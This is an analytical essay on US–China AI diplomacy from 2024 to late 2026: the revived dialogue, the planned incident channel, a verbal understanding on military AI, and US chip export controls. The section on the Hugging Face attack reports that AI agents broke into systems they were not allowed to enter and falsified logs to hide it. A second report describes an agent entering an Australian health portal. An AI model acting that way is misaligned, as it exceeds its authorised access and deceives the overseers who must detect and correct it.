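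That month, Trump and Xi agreed to begin a new dialogue between their governments, as the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed to the South China Morning Post (2026). Alarm over Mythos, a powerful new model from the American company Anthropic, had prompted the two sides to explore the idea, and the Geneva talks seem to have had less influence.

### Was the Geneva meeting worthwhile?

The Geneva meeting looked more successful in the days after it than it did two years later. RSIS thought it set a useful precedent, given how tense relations were. Experts quoted in *Talks open window for cooperation* (Xu and Yang, 2024), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, saw a new platform for the two countries to learn from each other's approaches to governing AI. Geopolitechs calls it a "setting up the table" meeting and considers it an achievement that the two sides could discuss AI calmly.

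Center is much harsher. In WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026), he says the Americans took their mandate seriously while the Chinese, though professional and courteous, "decided to play for geopolitical advantage". This matches what the four attendees told the Los Angeles Times, but Center may be one of the four, so the accounts may not be independent. He also helped lead the talks, which gives him an interest in blaming the other side for their failure. I know of no similarly frank account from a Chinese participant.

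Mismatched delegations explain only part of the failure. Even if China had sent its best AI specialists, they would have met Americans with orders not to discuss chips or technical cooperation, so Beijing could reasonably ask what it would gain. The Americans had come to discuss dangers that the Chinese side did not yet take seriously, and a more senior Chinese delegation would not necessarily have changed that.

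Helen Toner, an analyst at Georgetown University and former OpenAI board member, said at the time that the talks would be a success if they continued. By that standard they failed, since no second round followed for at least two years, and the governments needed a new agreement between their presidents to start again.

But talks can be useful even if they don't lead to more talks. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) cites former officials who said that such meetings give Washington insight into China's advances and weaknesses in AI. In Geneva, the Americans learned that Chinese officials cared more about access to chips than about losing control of AI, though Xi's complaint at Woodside had already made this fairly clear. This priority also suggests that China might open a negotiation over compute by demanding an end to the American restrictions before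 it discussed any limit of its own, much as it has told the United States to cut its nuclear arsenal first.

By September 2026, Center thought that China's attitude might have changed. More Chinese researchers took the risks seriously, the country's leaders spoke more openly about safety, and having several capable models of its own had given China confidence. He could also imagine Beijing leaving the United States to worry about safety while Chinese companies sold their models around the world.

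## The US–China AI dialogue of 2026

Two years after Geneva, the United States and China resumed official talks on AI, with different people in charge. By early December, they had announced one working session in September and a plan for an incident channel. An American official also described a spoken understanding on military AI that Trump and Xi reached in November.

### From Beijing to New York

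Trump visited China from 13 to 15 May 2026. On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun announced that the two leaders had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, told CNBC that the two countries would work out best practices for keeping advanced AI models away from non-state actors, Semafor reported.

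Misuse by terrorists and criminal gangs was an easier subject for Beijing than the American worries about runaway AI in Geneva, because both governments could discuss it without admitting that their own systems were dangerous. Both feared such misuse, according to South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026). Bessent had also warned that AI could help attackers hit American banks on a large scale, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Carnegie expected Chinese models to catch up soon with the American ones that were finding long-hidden software flaws.

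In July, Chinese state media and commentators suggested that Washington wanted the talks because it feared losing the AI race. According to Asia Times (2026), they pointed to the AI partnerships China had formed with 28 countries at a Shanghai conference on 17 July. The conference cannot be why Washington first wanted the talks, since Trump and Xi had agreed on the dialogue two months earlier. The same commentators predicted that Washington would tighten its controls on Chinese AI whatever happened in the talks, and it tightened them in November.

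The first session was part of a trade negotiation. On Sunday 20 September, Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, at the New York headquarters of the bank JPMorgan. They discussed AI, tariffs and critical minerals for several hours, according to the Taiwanese news report *透露與何立峰會談「非常成功」 貝森特：美中建立AI對話機制* (UDN). The Chinese account, China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), covers AI in one sentence at the end.

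Bessent said afterwards that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of incidents, including those that affect national security. He argued that the world's two largest AI powers needed to be more open with each other. According to UDN, Greer added that the discussion of AI had not touched on American export controls. The Chinese delegation had protested against those controls in Geneva. Greer's remark covers only the AI part of the meeting, and the same people were also there to discuss trade.

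The talks continued in New York and Washington until 23 September. The next day, China's Commerce Ministry described them as the eighth round of trade consultations and said they had included the first AI dialogue under that arrangement, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The two delegations had therefore held the first session before their presidents announced the dialogue. Neither government has said how long the delegations spent on AI or which technical experts took part.

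### Two texts from the September summit

Xi was in Washington from 23 to 25 September. Late on the evening of the 25th, the White House published the results of the visit in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) includes its passage on AI. China announced an eight-point consensus the next day, and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) gives the points on AI in English.

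| | White House | China |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | A dialogue on artificial intelligence |
| Status | "Established" | Agreed to establish |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | In November |
| Scope | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI | To exchange views on AI-related risks and benefits |
| Incident channel | Agreed to establish one for "SI incidents" | Agreed to establish one for AI-related incidents |
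| Computing power, in the passage on AI | No mention | No mention |

These texts are much more alike than the two accounts of the Geneva talks. Officials probably agreed on the sentence about risks and benefits, and then each side used its own name for the technology.

The difference in names should not matter much, because Trump uses "super intelligence" for all AI. He thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. But the terms of the channel would still need a definition. An ordinary software agent that breaks into a hospital's network is not superintelligent in the usual sense, so an official could take the American name literally to avoid reporting the break-in.

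The timing is also slightly ambiguous. On 28 September, the Commerce Ministry gave the deadline as the end of November, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. The Korea Times wrote that the White House's "next exchange" might mean the meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen. On that reading, Washington could say it had met the deadline even if the AI delegations held no further talks.

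At a press briefing that day, a foreign reporter suggested to Guo that the arrangement reflected American thinking more than Chinese. China had favoured broad international cooperation, including ethical rules, while Washington wanted something limited to safety and warnings between particular countries. According to the Hong Kong financial news service ET Net, Guo did not dispute this. He replied that the United Nations should remain the main channel for governing AI, and that China was also willing to talk to the United States through an "inter-governmental dialogue on AI", in the wording of Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

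The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on how to prevent crises between their armed forces and communicate during them, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The memorandum is separate from the AI channel, but an incident involving a military AI system could require both. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw the emphasis on working-level contacts as an attempt to make good relations depend less on the two presidents.

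### November, and the session nobody has confirmed

On 10 November, Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that the dialogue should protect both countries from shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. He also expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). This went further than the September texts, which cover only risks and benefits. If the two governments tested models in similar ways, they could compare how dangerous the models were, but they would not learn how many chips each side had.

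Bessent warned in the same speech against "illusions" about the differences between the two countries. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he expected Trump's meeting with Xi to advance the dialogue. The two presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, shortly before their joint summit with Putin.

A Taiwanese report, UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, said that both sides had formally confirmed 27 November as the date of the next AI session, and that their teams had been meeting in person and online to settle the agenda and participants. There was no public report by early December that the session had taken place, so any results are unknown.

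The silence may mean that the governments postponed the session. China's Commerce Ministry can be quick to publicise such talks. It announced the first meeting of a new farm trade group on 25 November, one day after it ended, according to News' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026). But both governments also said little about the September session, and they may have preferred to wait until Trump and Xi met again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

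### What the leaders agreed on military AI

On 20 November, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen to keep humans involved in military decisions, which he called one of the main achievements of the trip. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes two versions from the same interview, one that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes and another that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

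These are very different promises. If a commander orders an attack by a hundred drones that choose their own targets, a human has launched the operation, which satisfies the promise about major operations. But the drones decide whom to kill, which breaks the promise about any military decision. Many existing weapons, such as guns that fire automatically at incoming missiles, would also be hard to reconcile with a strict reading of that promise.

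According to VOA, none of the statements released after the talks included either version of the agreement. China's foreign ministry wrote more generally that the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. The Czech news site Centrum.cz, in *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, noted that the ministry mentioned no specific limits on military systems.

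The only public evidence for a Chinese promise about military operations is one American official's account of a private conversation. Bessent had just returned from Shenzhen and may have reported it correctly, but he had an interest in presenting the trip as a success. Beijing could later deny making the promise without contradicting anything it has published. The Lima statement of 2024 was narrower, but both governments published it in almost the same words.

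Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that a vague understanding might not help much, because the Chinese army wants AI so that it can decide faster than its enemies, and commanders under pressure may come to rely on the AI's recommendations. He thinks governments should first work out which decisions humans must make and how an AI error could start or prolong a war. Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing, takes a similar view of nuclear command systems. It considers a complete ban on AI in those systems unrealistic and recommends looking for red lines that both sides could accept.

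TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor it. The agreement would not slow the growth of either country's computing power. In the same interview, Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead and that "the proper chip restrictions" would be in place. The Commerce Department had tightened chip restrictions on 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi.

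### How an incident channel would have to work

Neither government has said who would answer a message on the incident channel or what would happen next, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted two days before the Shenzhen meeting. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, gave VOA the most detailed public outline.

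Companies run most of the leading AI systems, so a government may not know when something has gone wrong. Triolo therefore thinks that before the channel could work, both governments would need rules requiring the major companies to report serious incidents. Such a rule could be short, but it would have to define an incident, name the office that receives the report, set a deadline and penalize companies that fail to report.

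A reporting duty for companies may be difficult to adopt in Washington because it is a form of regulation, even if a light one. When Trump agreed to the alert system in September, he also said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. Without a reporting duty, the United States could pass on only what companies chose to reveal, and a company facing lawsuits or a fall in its share price has good reason to delay disclosure.

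The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents are serious enough for a warning. Triolo suggests that one likely trigger is unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country by an AI agent, which is an AI system that carries out a series of actions by itself. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

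Chan's threshold would produce fewer warnings, so officials would be more likely to take each one seriously. But by the time a hospital has shut down, its government already knows that something is wrong. Triolo's threshold could produce a warning before an agent moving through the network had done any damage. It would also produce many more warnings, some about break-ins that turned out to be trivial. A compromise would be to send technical teams everything above Triolo's threshold and alert senior officials only about cases that meet Chan's.

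Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A government might report an accident to avoid being blamed for an attack. It would not use the channel to announce its own attack, and it might not learn of an attack by criminals operating from its territory until the victim complained.

Triolo thinks the channel would also need dedicated technical staff on duty at each end, perhaps at the existing AI safety institutes or at new regulatory bodies. Sisson says news of an incident affecting nuclear command should reach both countries' leaders quickly. The US–China channel does not yet have a publicly named office to operate it, unlike the American and Russian cyber lines of 2013.

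The last problem is secrecy, which Triolo thinks will determine whether the channel lasts. To help the other side defend itself, a warning should explain how the agent got in. But that explanation would also show how to attack any other systems that still have the same flaw, and it might reveal how capable an unreleased model is. Governments could limit the first message to the time of the incident, the network addresses involved and whether the agent was still running. They could then send the technical details only after the companies had repaired the flaw, though this would make the warning less useful.

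### Testing the channel on the Hugging Face attack

An incident in July 2026 shows how much would depend on the details. During a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share AI models. The agents tried to hide their actions by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report relayed by VOA. OpenAI described the episode in August in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The incident channel did not exist then, so the last column of this table is hypothetical.

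| Date | What happened | What could have gone through the channel |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face | Nothing, because OpenAI had not yet traced the attack to its own agents |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack | A question from Washington to Beijing about an attacker whose identity was still unknown |
| 20 July | OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible | A warning from Washington to Beijing, after OpenAI had told the US government |

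If American law had given OpenAI 24 hours to report to Washington, and the agreement with China had given Washington another 24 hours to send a warning, Beijing would have received it on 22 July. That was nine days after the attack ended and six days after Hugging Face made it public. The only significant new information in the warning would have been who was responsible.

Washington might not have had to send the message. The incident would have met Triolo's threshold, because the agents gained unauthorised access to a site in one of the two countries. Whether it met Chan's would depend on how much economic harm they did. Because both companies were American, an American official could have called the incident a domestic matter. Beijing would still have wanted to know, since agents that could get into Hugging Face might also have been able to get into Chinese networks.

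The channel would matter more if the agents had belonged to a Chinese laboratory. American investigators would then have traced an attack on an American company to computers in China, and the laboratory might not have known for up to nine days that its agents were responsible. Tsinghua CISS warns that governments could mistake such incidents for deliberate escalation. A duty to warn would not have helped during that time, because the Chinese government would have had nothing to report.

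A channel for questions would have been more useful. Washington could have sent the addresses involved and asked Beijing to find out who controlled them and cut them off. Beijing could have answered truthfully that it did not know yet. American officials might have doubted this, since Moscow had denied responsibility when they used the cyber link in 2016, but they would have had more reason to believe it if the computers had gone offline within hours. The channel's speed therefore depends less on the phone line than on how quickly laboratories notice what their agents are doing, and falsified logs delay detection.

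An agreement between two countries also leaves out everyone else. According to VOA, Australia later reported that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health data portal. A US–China channel would not have warned Australia, even if it had worked perfectly.

### Why finance and trade officials lead the talks

Diplomats and White House technology advisers led the Geneva talks. In 2026, Bessent and He lead both the trade negotiations and the AI dialogue. Neither government has fully explained the change. The trade teams were already meeting regularly, so adding AI to their agenda was probably easier than creating a new body.

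Under this arrangement, higher-ranking officials lead the dialogue than in Geneva. The arrangement may also help the dialogue continue, because tariff deadlines keep bringing the trade teams back together. After Geneva, nothing forced the two governments to schedule a second round.

But it also ties AI to trade relations. The two governments extended their trade truce by only two months beyond 10 November, according to Mint. China had wanted it to last until the end of Trump's term, and the United States had offered six months, according to Financial Times sources cited by UDN. If the truce collapses, the AI dialogue could stop for reasons unrelated to AI, much as China suspended nuclear talks in 2024 over arms sales to Taiwan.

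Trade officials are also used to trading concessions. Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, has suggested that Washington consider loosening export controls in return for an AI safety pact, according to Domino Theory's *How chip export controls might factor into the U.S.-China AI safety dialogue*. Beijing has shown some interest in such relief. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) concluded that China hoped to head off new American tariffs and export controls. Mallaby's exchange might make AI safer, but it would not limit compute, because China would have more computing power and the United States would have no less.

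A finance ministry seems an odd choice to negotiate a limit on computing power, since it does not test AI models and cannot speak for the armed forces or the intelligence agencies, which would want a say. But a limit on chips would depend on knowing who made them, who bought them and where they went, and trade officials know more about this than most nuclear negotiators do. In Washington, though, the officials with the most relevant knowledge work at the Commerce Department, which administers the chip controls. Bessent had publicly disagreed with its head, Howard Lutnick, over those controls, according to The Straits Times, so he may not be able to promise much about chips on his own.

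China has a similar problem. The Commerce Ministry describes the dialogue as part of the trade consultations, while the Foreign Ministry calls it an inter-governmental dialogue. China used the same name for the Geneva talks, in which the Foreign Ministry led its side, according to World Journal's *落實元首共識 中國外交部：將與美展開AI議題政府對話*. The Foreign Ministry may be repeating the name out of habit, or it may still claim responsibility for AI talks. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that responsibility is fragmented in both countries, and that each needs institutions that can evaluate AI systems and speak with enough authority to sustain an agreement.

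### What the experts expect

American experts expected little from the November session. Sisson did not expect a breakthrough, and Chris McGuire had already doubted that US–China relations allowed much more than the September results. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the most realistic goal, which he called "the low-hanging fruit", was a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do at home to reduce them.

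Some supporters of the dialogue want to keep it separate from arms control. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends a modest exchange of technical practices on subjects such as cybersecurity and AI reliability, with no negotiated agreement and no discussion of export controls. It also recommends that each delegation combine senior officials with technical experts. This approach would probably make the talks easier to sustain, but it would also prevent them from leading directly to compute limits, because limits on chips are hard to discuss without mentioning existing export controls.

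Asia Society is a little more ambitious. It expects a process of at least one or two years to produce several loosely connected arrangements rather than a single arms-control treaty. These would include contacts between technical bodies and small confidence-building measures. They would begin with cybersecurity and biological misuse, and might later cover AI systems that improve themselves or escape control.

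Chinese experts have mostly welcomed the dialogue. Before the May summit, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for the official talks to resume, and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic risks, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. Tsinghua CISS wants both governments to move quickly and is encouraged that the heads of leading laboratories in both countries now talk more openly about preparing for AI as capable as humans. These views may not be typical. The newsletter cautions that the experts it quotes do not speak for the government, and those who attend conferences in Davos and Munich are likely to be those who favour talking to foreigners.

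A commentary of 1 October from the state-run China Economic Net gives a better idea of what Beijing might want from the talks. It proposes that the two countries discuss the boundaries of AI's use, ways to keep systems under control, malicious use and emergencies. It also argues that technological and trade barriers raise the cost of innovation and reduce the room for cooperation. It calls for fewer restrictions on technology and does not suggest that both countries accept a common restriction.

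Gilad Abiri, writing in the Chinese magazine Caixin on 24 November, thinks the next subject should be what developers must do before they release a powerful system, since an incident channel is useful only after something has gone wrong. Even this would govern how companies behave without reducing the number of chips they could buy.

### Chips and compute in the talks of 2024 and 2026

China raised chips as a grievance in Geneva, but Greer says they did not come up in the AI discussions of September 2026. In a July call about trade, He raised concerns with Bessent about recent American trade curbs, according to a Global Times headline. No public account of any of the meetings below mentions a proposal for both countries to limit their computing power.

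| Meeting | Led by | What it covered on AI | Did China raise chips as a grievance? | Did anyone propose a mutual compute limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, 14 May 2024 | Chhabra and Center; Yang | Risks, governance, misuse, the role of the United Nations | Yes, by protesting against American restrictions | No public sign |
| Lima, 16 November 2024 | Biden and Xi | Human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | Not in the published passages on AI | No public sign |
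| Beijing, 13–15 May 2026 | Trump and Xi | Agreement to hold a new dialogue | Not in the announcement of the dialogue | No public sign |
| New York and Washington, 20–23 September 2026 | Bessent and He | Risks and benefits, notification of incidents | No, according to Greer | No public sign |
| Washington, 23–25 September 2026 | Trump and Xi | Creation of the dialogue and the incident channel | Not in the published passages on AI | No public sign |
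| Shenzhen, 19 November 2026 | Trump and Xi | Human control of AI; also military operations, according to Bessent | None reported | No public sign |
| Session reportedly set for 27 November 2026 | Not confirmed | Unknown | Unknown | No public sign |

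## Export controls on chips as a one-sided limit on compute

None of the talks since 2024 has produced a limit on compute, but the United States has limited China's compute since October 2022, when it began to restrict Chinese access to advanced AI chips. China never agreed to these restrictions, and they do not limit American computing power.

### From October 2022 to January 2026

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the first controls on 7 October 2022, aiming to restrict China's ability to produce advanced military systems, speed up military decisions and commit human rights abuses. According to Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls Targeting China's Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Industries* (2022), the measures were "at present, unilateral", and their long-term effect would depend on whether allies with their own chip industries adopted similar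 ones.

The 2022 rule covered chips that were fast both at calculating and at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia responded with versions for China that had slower links but calculated just as fast. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed that gap. It replaced the test of link speed with one of performance density, which is processing power relative to the size of the chip, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* explains. It also extended the licence requirements to 43 countries to stop Chinese buyers from using middlemen. Nvidia then designed another chip for China, the H20, that stayed just under the new thresholds.

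In April 2025, the Trump administration told Nvidia it would need a licence for the H20 as well, which amounted to a ban. The administration reversed the decision in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales in China. In December, after a meeting with Xi, Trump said he would also allow sales of the much faster H200 to approved Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. BIS had previously presumed it would refuse licences for such chips, but now promised to consider each application on its merits.

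### How the rules grade a chip

BIS grades chips by their total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = peak speed in trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip works with. Shorter numbers are less precise but quicker to process, so a chip's speed often doubles when the bit length halves. TPP is speed multiplied by bit length, so it stays the same when this happens. The H20, for example, performs 148 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 296 trillion on 8-bit numbers, and its TPP is 2,368 in both cases. Nvidia also advertises higher speeds for data with many zeros, which are not counted in TPP.

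| | H20 | H200 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak speed on 16-bit numbers, in trillions of operations per second | 148 | 989 |
| TPP | 148 × 16 = 2,368 | 989 × 16 = 15,824 |
| Memory bandwidth, in gigabytes per second | 4,000 | 4,800 |
| Under the 2023 thresholds | Just below | Far above |

The main threshold of the 2023 rule is a TPP of 4,800. A lower tier covers chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a performance density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. The H20 measures about 814 square millimetres, which gives it a density of 2.9. It fell outside the lower tier because its TPP was 32 points too low for the first test and its density was 0.3 too low for the second.

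The January 2026 rule allows case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 qualifies easily. AMD's MI325X, which the rule also names, has a TPP of about 20,900, so BIS seems to have set the limits to fit products it already meant to allow.

TPP does not account for memory, which matters a great deal for running a trained model. The H20 has only 15 percent of the H200's TPP but 83 percent of its memory bandwidth. BIS has been able to deal with such problems without Beijing's agreement by changing the test, first replacing link speed with performance density and then adding memory bandwidth.

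### Renting chips outside China

The controls on shipments barred Chinese companies from buying the best American chips, but apparently not from renting time on them in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of AI chips as data centres there began to serve Chinese customers. BIS had once advised that providing computing power fell outside its rules because the provider did not ship anything to the user, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

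BIS changed course on 16 November 2026, when it released a rule called "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors". The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total. The same applies to companies from Macau and other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centres that share their work over a network count as one. Data centres already over the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

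Twelve million TPP is the peak computing power of about 750 H100s or H200s, according to TechCrunch's estimate in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The formula gives nearly the same answer:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 chips

If these chips ran for a year at 30 percent of their peak speed, they would perform about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly a third of the estimated compute used to train GPT-4. A Chinese company could still rent enough chips under the threshold to run a popular service or train a small model, but training a leading model would take years.

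However, the threshold does not cap the total compute China can rent, because it applies to each data centre or linked group separately. Ten unconnected data centres could each offer Chinese customers 700 H200s without a licence. BIS will also consider applications above the threshold case by case, according to The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), and the rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that select content for social media users.

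The legal basis is open to challenge. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it lacked that authority. BIS now maintains that such arrangements have violated its rules since 2023. If a court disagreed, part of the limit on China's compute could disappear without either government deciding to lift it.

### What makes a control different from an agreed limit

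American export controls bind companies. A Chinese firm that obtains a smuggled Nvidia chip may break American law, but the Chinese government has not broken a promise, because it never agreed to the controls. Under a negotiated limit, the Chinese and American governments would each have to stop their own companies from exceeding it.

Washington would also have to offer something in return, such as a ceiling on American chips. The January rule does the opposite, since one of its stated aims is to prevent China's advanced computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. Nvidia can sell H200s to China only if it shows that it will ship no more than half as many there as to customers in the United States. This looks a little like the fixed ratio of a naval treaty, but applies to one product at a time. If American customers had bought one million H200s and three million newer,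 faster chips, Nvidia could ship 500,000 H200s to China, which would be an eighth of the American total rather than half.

The checks are also one-sided. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment before it leaves the United States, and the Chinese buyer must screen its own customers. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier to a data centre outside China is expected to keep records of who owns the centre's customers and to treat missing information as a warning sign. These checks produce some of the information that a treaty's inspectors would want, but China learns nothing about American data centres from them and has no reason to trust records that only American officials can demand.

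The United States can end its export controls whenever it chooses. In January 2025, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that would have set chip quotas for many countries. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). It repealed most of the rule 18 months later. The H20 ban lasted about three months. By contrast, the missile freeze of 1972 was to last five years, so each side could plan around it. A Chinese official deciding how many domestic chips to order for 2028 can't plan around American controls that way, and would be wise to assume the worst.

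### Why selling chips for concessions does not create a ceiling

The two governments have already exchanged concessions on export controls. In September 2025, BIS extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to any firm at least half owned by those companies. It suspended this "affiliates rule" in November after trade negotiations with China (Swanson, 2025, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*). A Federal Register notice (2025) set the suspension to last until 9 November 2026, the day before the trade truce was due to expire. China suspended new export controls on rare earths, metals that many electronic products need.

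The H200 decision also followed a summit, but the reasons Americans gave for it were mostly commercial. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had argued that shutting American companies out of China could help their Chinese competitors. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, said that controlled sales would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem", according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). The government would also collect a 25 percent tariff on the chips as they passed through the United States.

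A sale of this kind cannot set a ceiling because it changes only one of the sources of China's computing power:

China's usable compute = licensed imports + smuggled chips + domestic chips + compute rented abroad

Suppose Washington licensed the export of 500,000 H200s to China in exchange for rare earths. The first term would rise by 500,000 H100-equivalents, since an H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, and China could keep adding to the other three. The United States would get the rare earths and could also keep adding chips. Under an agreed ceiling, China would have to keep the sum of all four terms below a fixed number, so each extra imported chip would leave less room for domestic ones.

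The official limit on which chips China may buy does not cap its total computing power either. On 20 November, Bessent described the H200 as the most advanced chip that China could buy with a licence, The Straits Times reported. But a country can make up for slower chips by using more of them, although it will need more electricity and more links between the chips.

### Do the controls give Washington leverage?

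Supporters can argue that the controls give Washington something to trade in a later negotiation over compute, as its anti-ballistic missile programme did in the missile talks. The trade would work only if Beijing wanted access to American chips badly enough to accept a ceiling on compute.

Beijing has shown surprisingly little interest in the H200. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported in July 2026 that deliveries were still negligible, even though Washington had licensed more buyers. The first chips arrived in August, when China let in a limited number under its own import licences. According to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), the American licences were thought to allow each buyer up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. By November, several large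 internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China in the three months to 25 October, then stopped shipping them. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told analysts about the halt on 17 November but did not explain it.

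Bessent blamed a "paucity of orders" and said that China was trying to build its own chips but was probably many years behind. That can't be the whole explanation, because Reuters reported that around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong after Beijing withheld approval for large-scale imports, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, also told TechCrunch that China had largely refused to accept deliveries, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

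The reported stockpile is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales. If that quarter's $2.4 billion in sales had included all 600,000 chips, they would have cost $4,000 each, but an H200 normally costs tens of thousands of dollars. Nvidia must have recorded most of the sales in another quarter or not at all, or the reported number of chips is too high. But even a much smaller stockpile would suggest that Chinese companies want more American chips than their government will let in.

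Permission to buy H200s is therefore a weak offer to Beijing, and access to rented compute may be a stronger one. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule might cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the next year, according to the same Vanguard USA article. At the rate of Nvidia's last quarter, direct sales to China would have been less than $10 billion a year. The forecast may be too high, and Kress expected no effect on total revenue because other customers were waiting for the chips. But if the forecast is even roughly right, Chinese companies depended far more on chips abroad than on chips they could import, and the November rule gave Washington more leverage than the H200 licences had.

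A second argument for the controls is that they keep the supply of chips traceable. Nvidia's chips come from one manufacturer in Taiwan, and a licence application names the buyer and its foreign users. An inspector counting China's chips could start from those records. But Washington gets this information by allowing sales, which means giving up the leverage it gets from withholding chips. Each sale it blocks gives a Chinese buyer a reason to turn to a smuggler or to Huawei, neither of which reports to BIS.

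### Do they push China away from a limit?

Critics of the controls argue that they drive China to make its own chips. Public figures on Chinese output are poor, which would itself be a problem for anyone trying to set a ceiling. In June 2025, Kessler told Congress that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported three months later that the company planned to make about 600,000 of its leading chip, the Ascend 910C, in 2026. A 910C has a peak speed of roughly 780 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 12,500. In terms of TPP, the whole year's planned production would equal:

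600,000 × 12,500 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 474,000 H200s

If Reuters was right about the stockpile, Beijing was keeping out more computing power than Huawei planned to produce in a year with its main AI chip. China evidently has a shortage that American chips could relieve, and its government would rather accept it than depend on them. James thought in August that the H200 had come too late because domestic chips already dominated the Chinese market.

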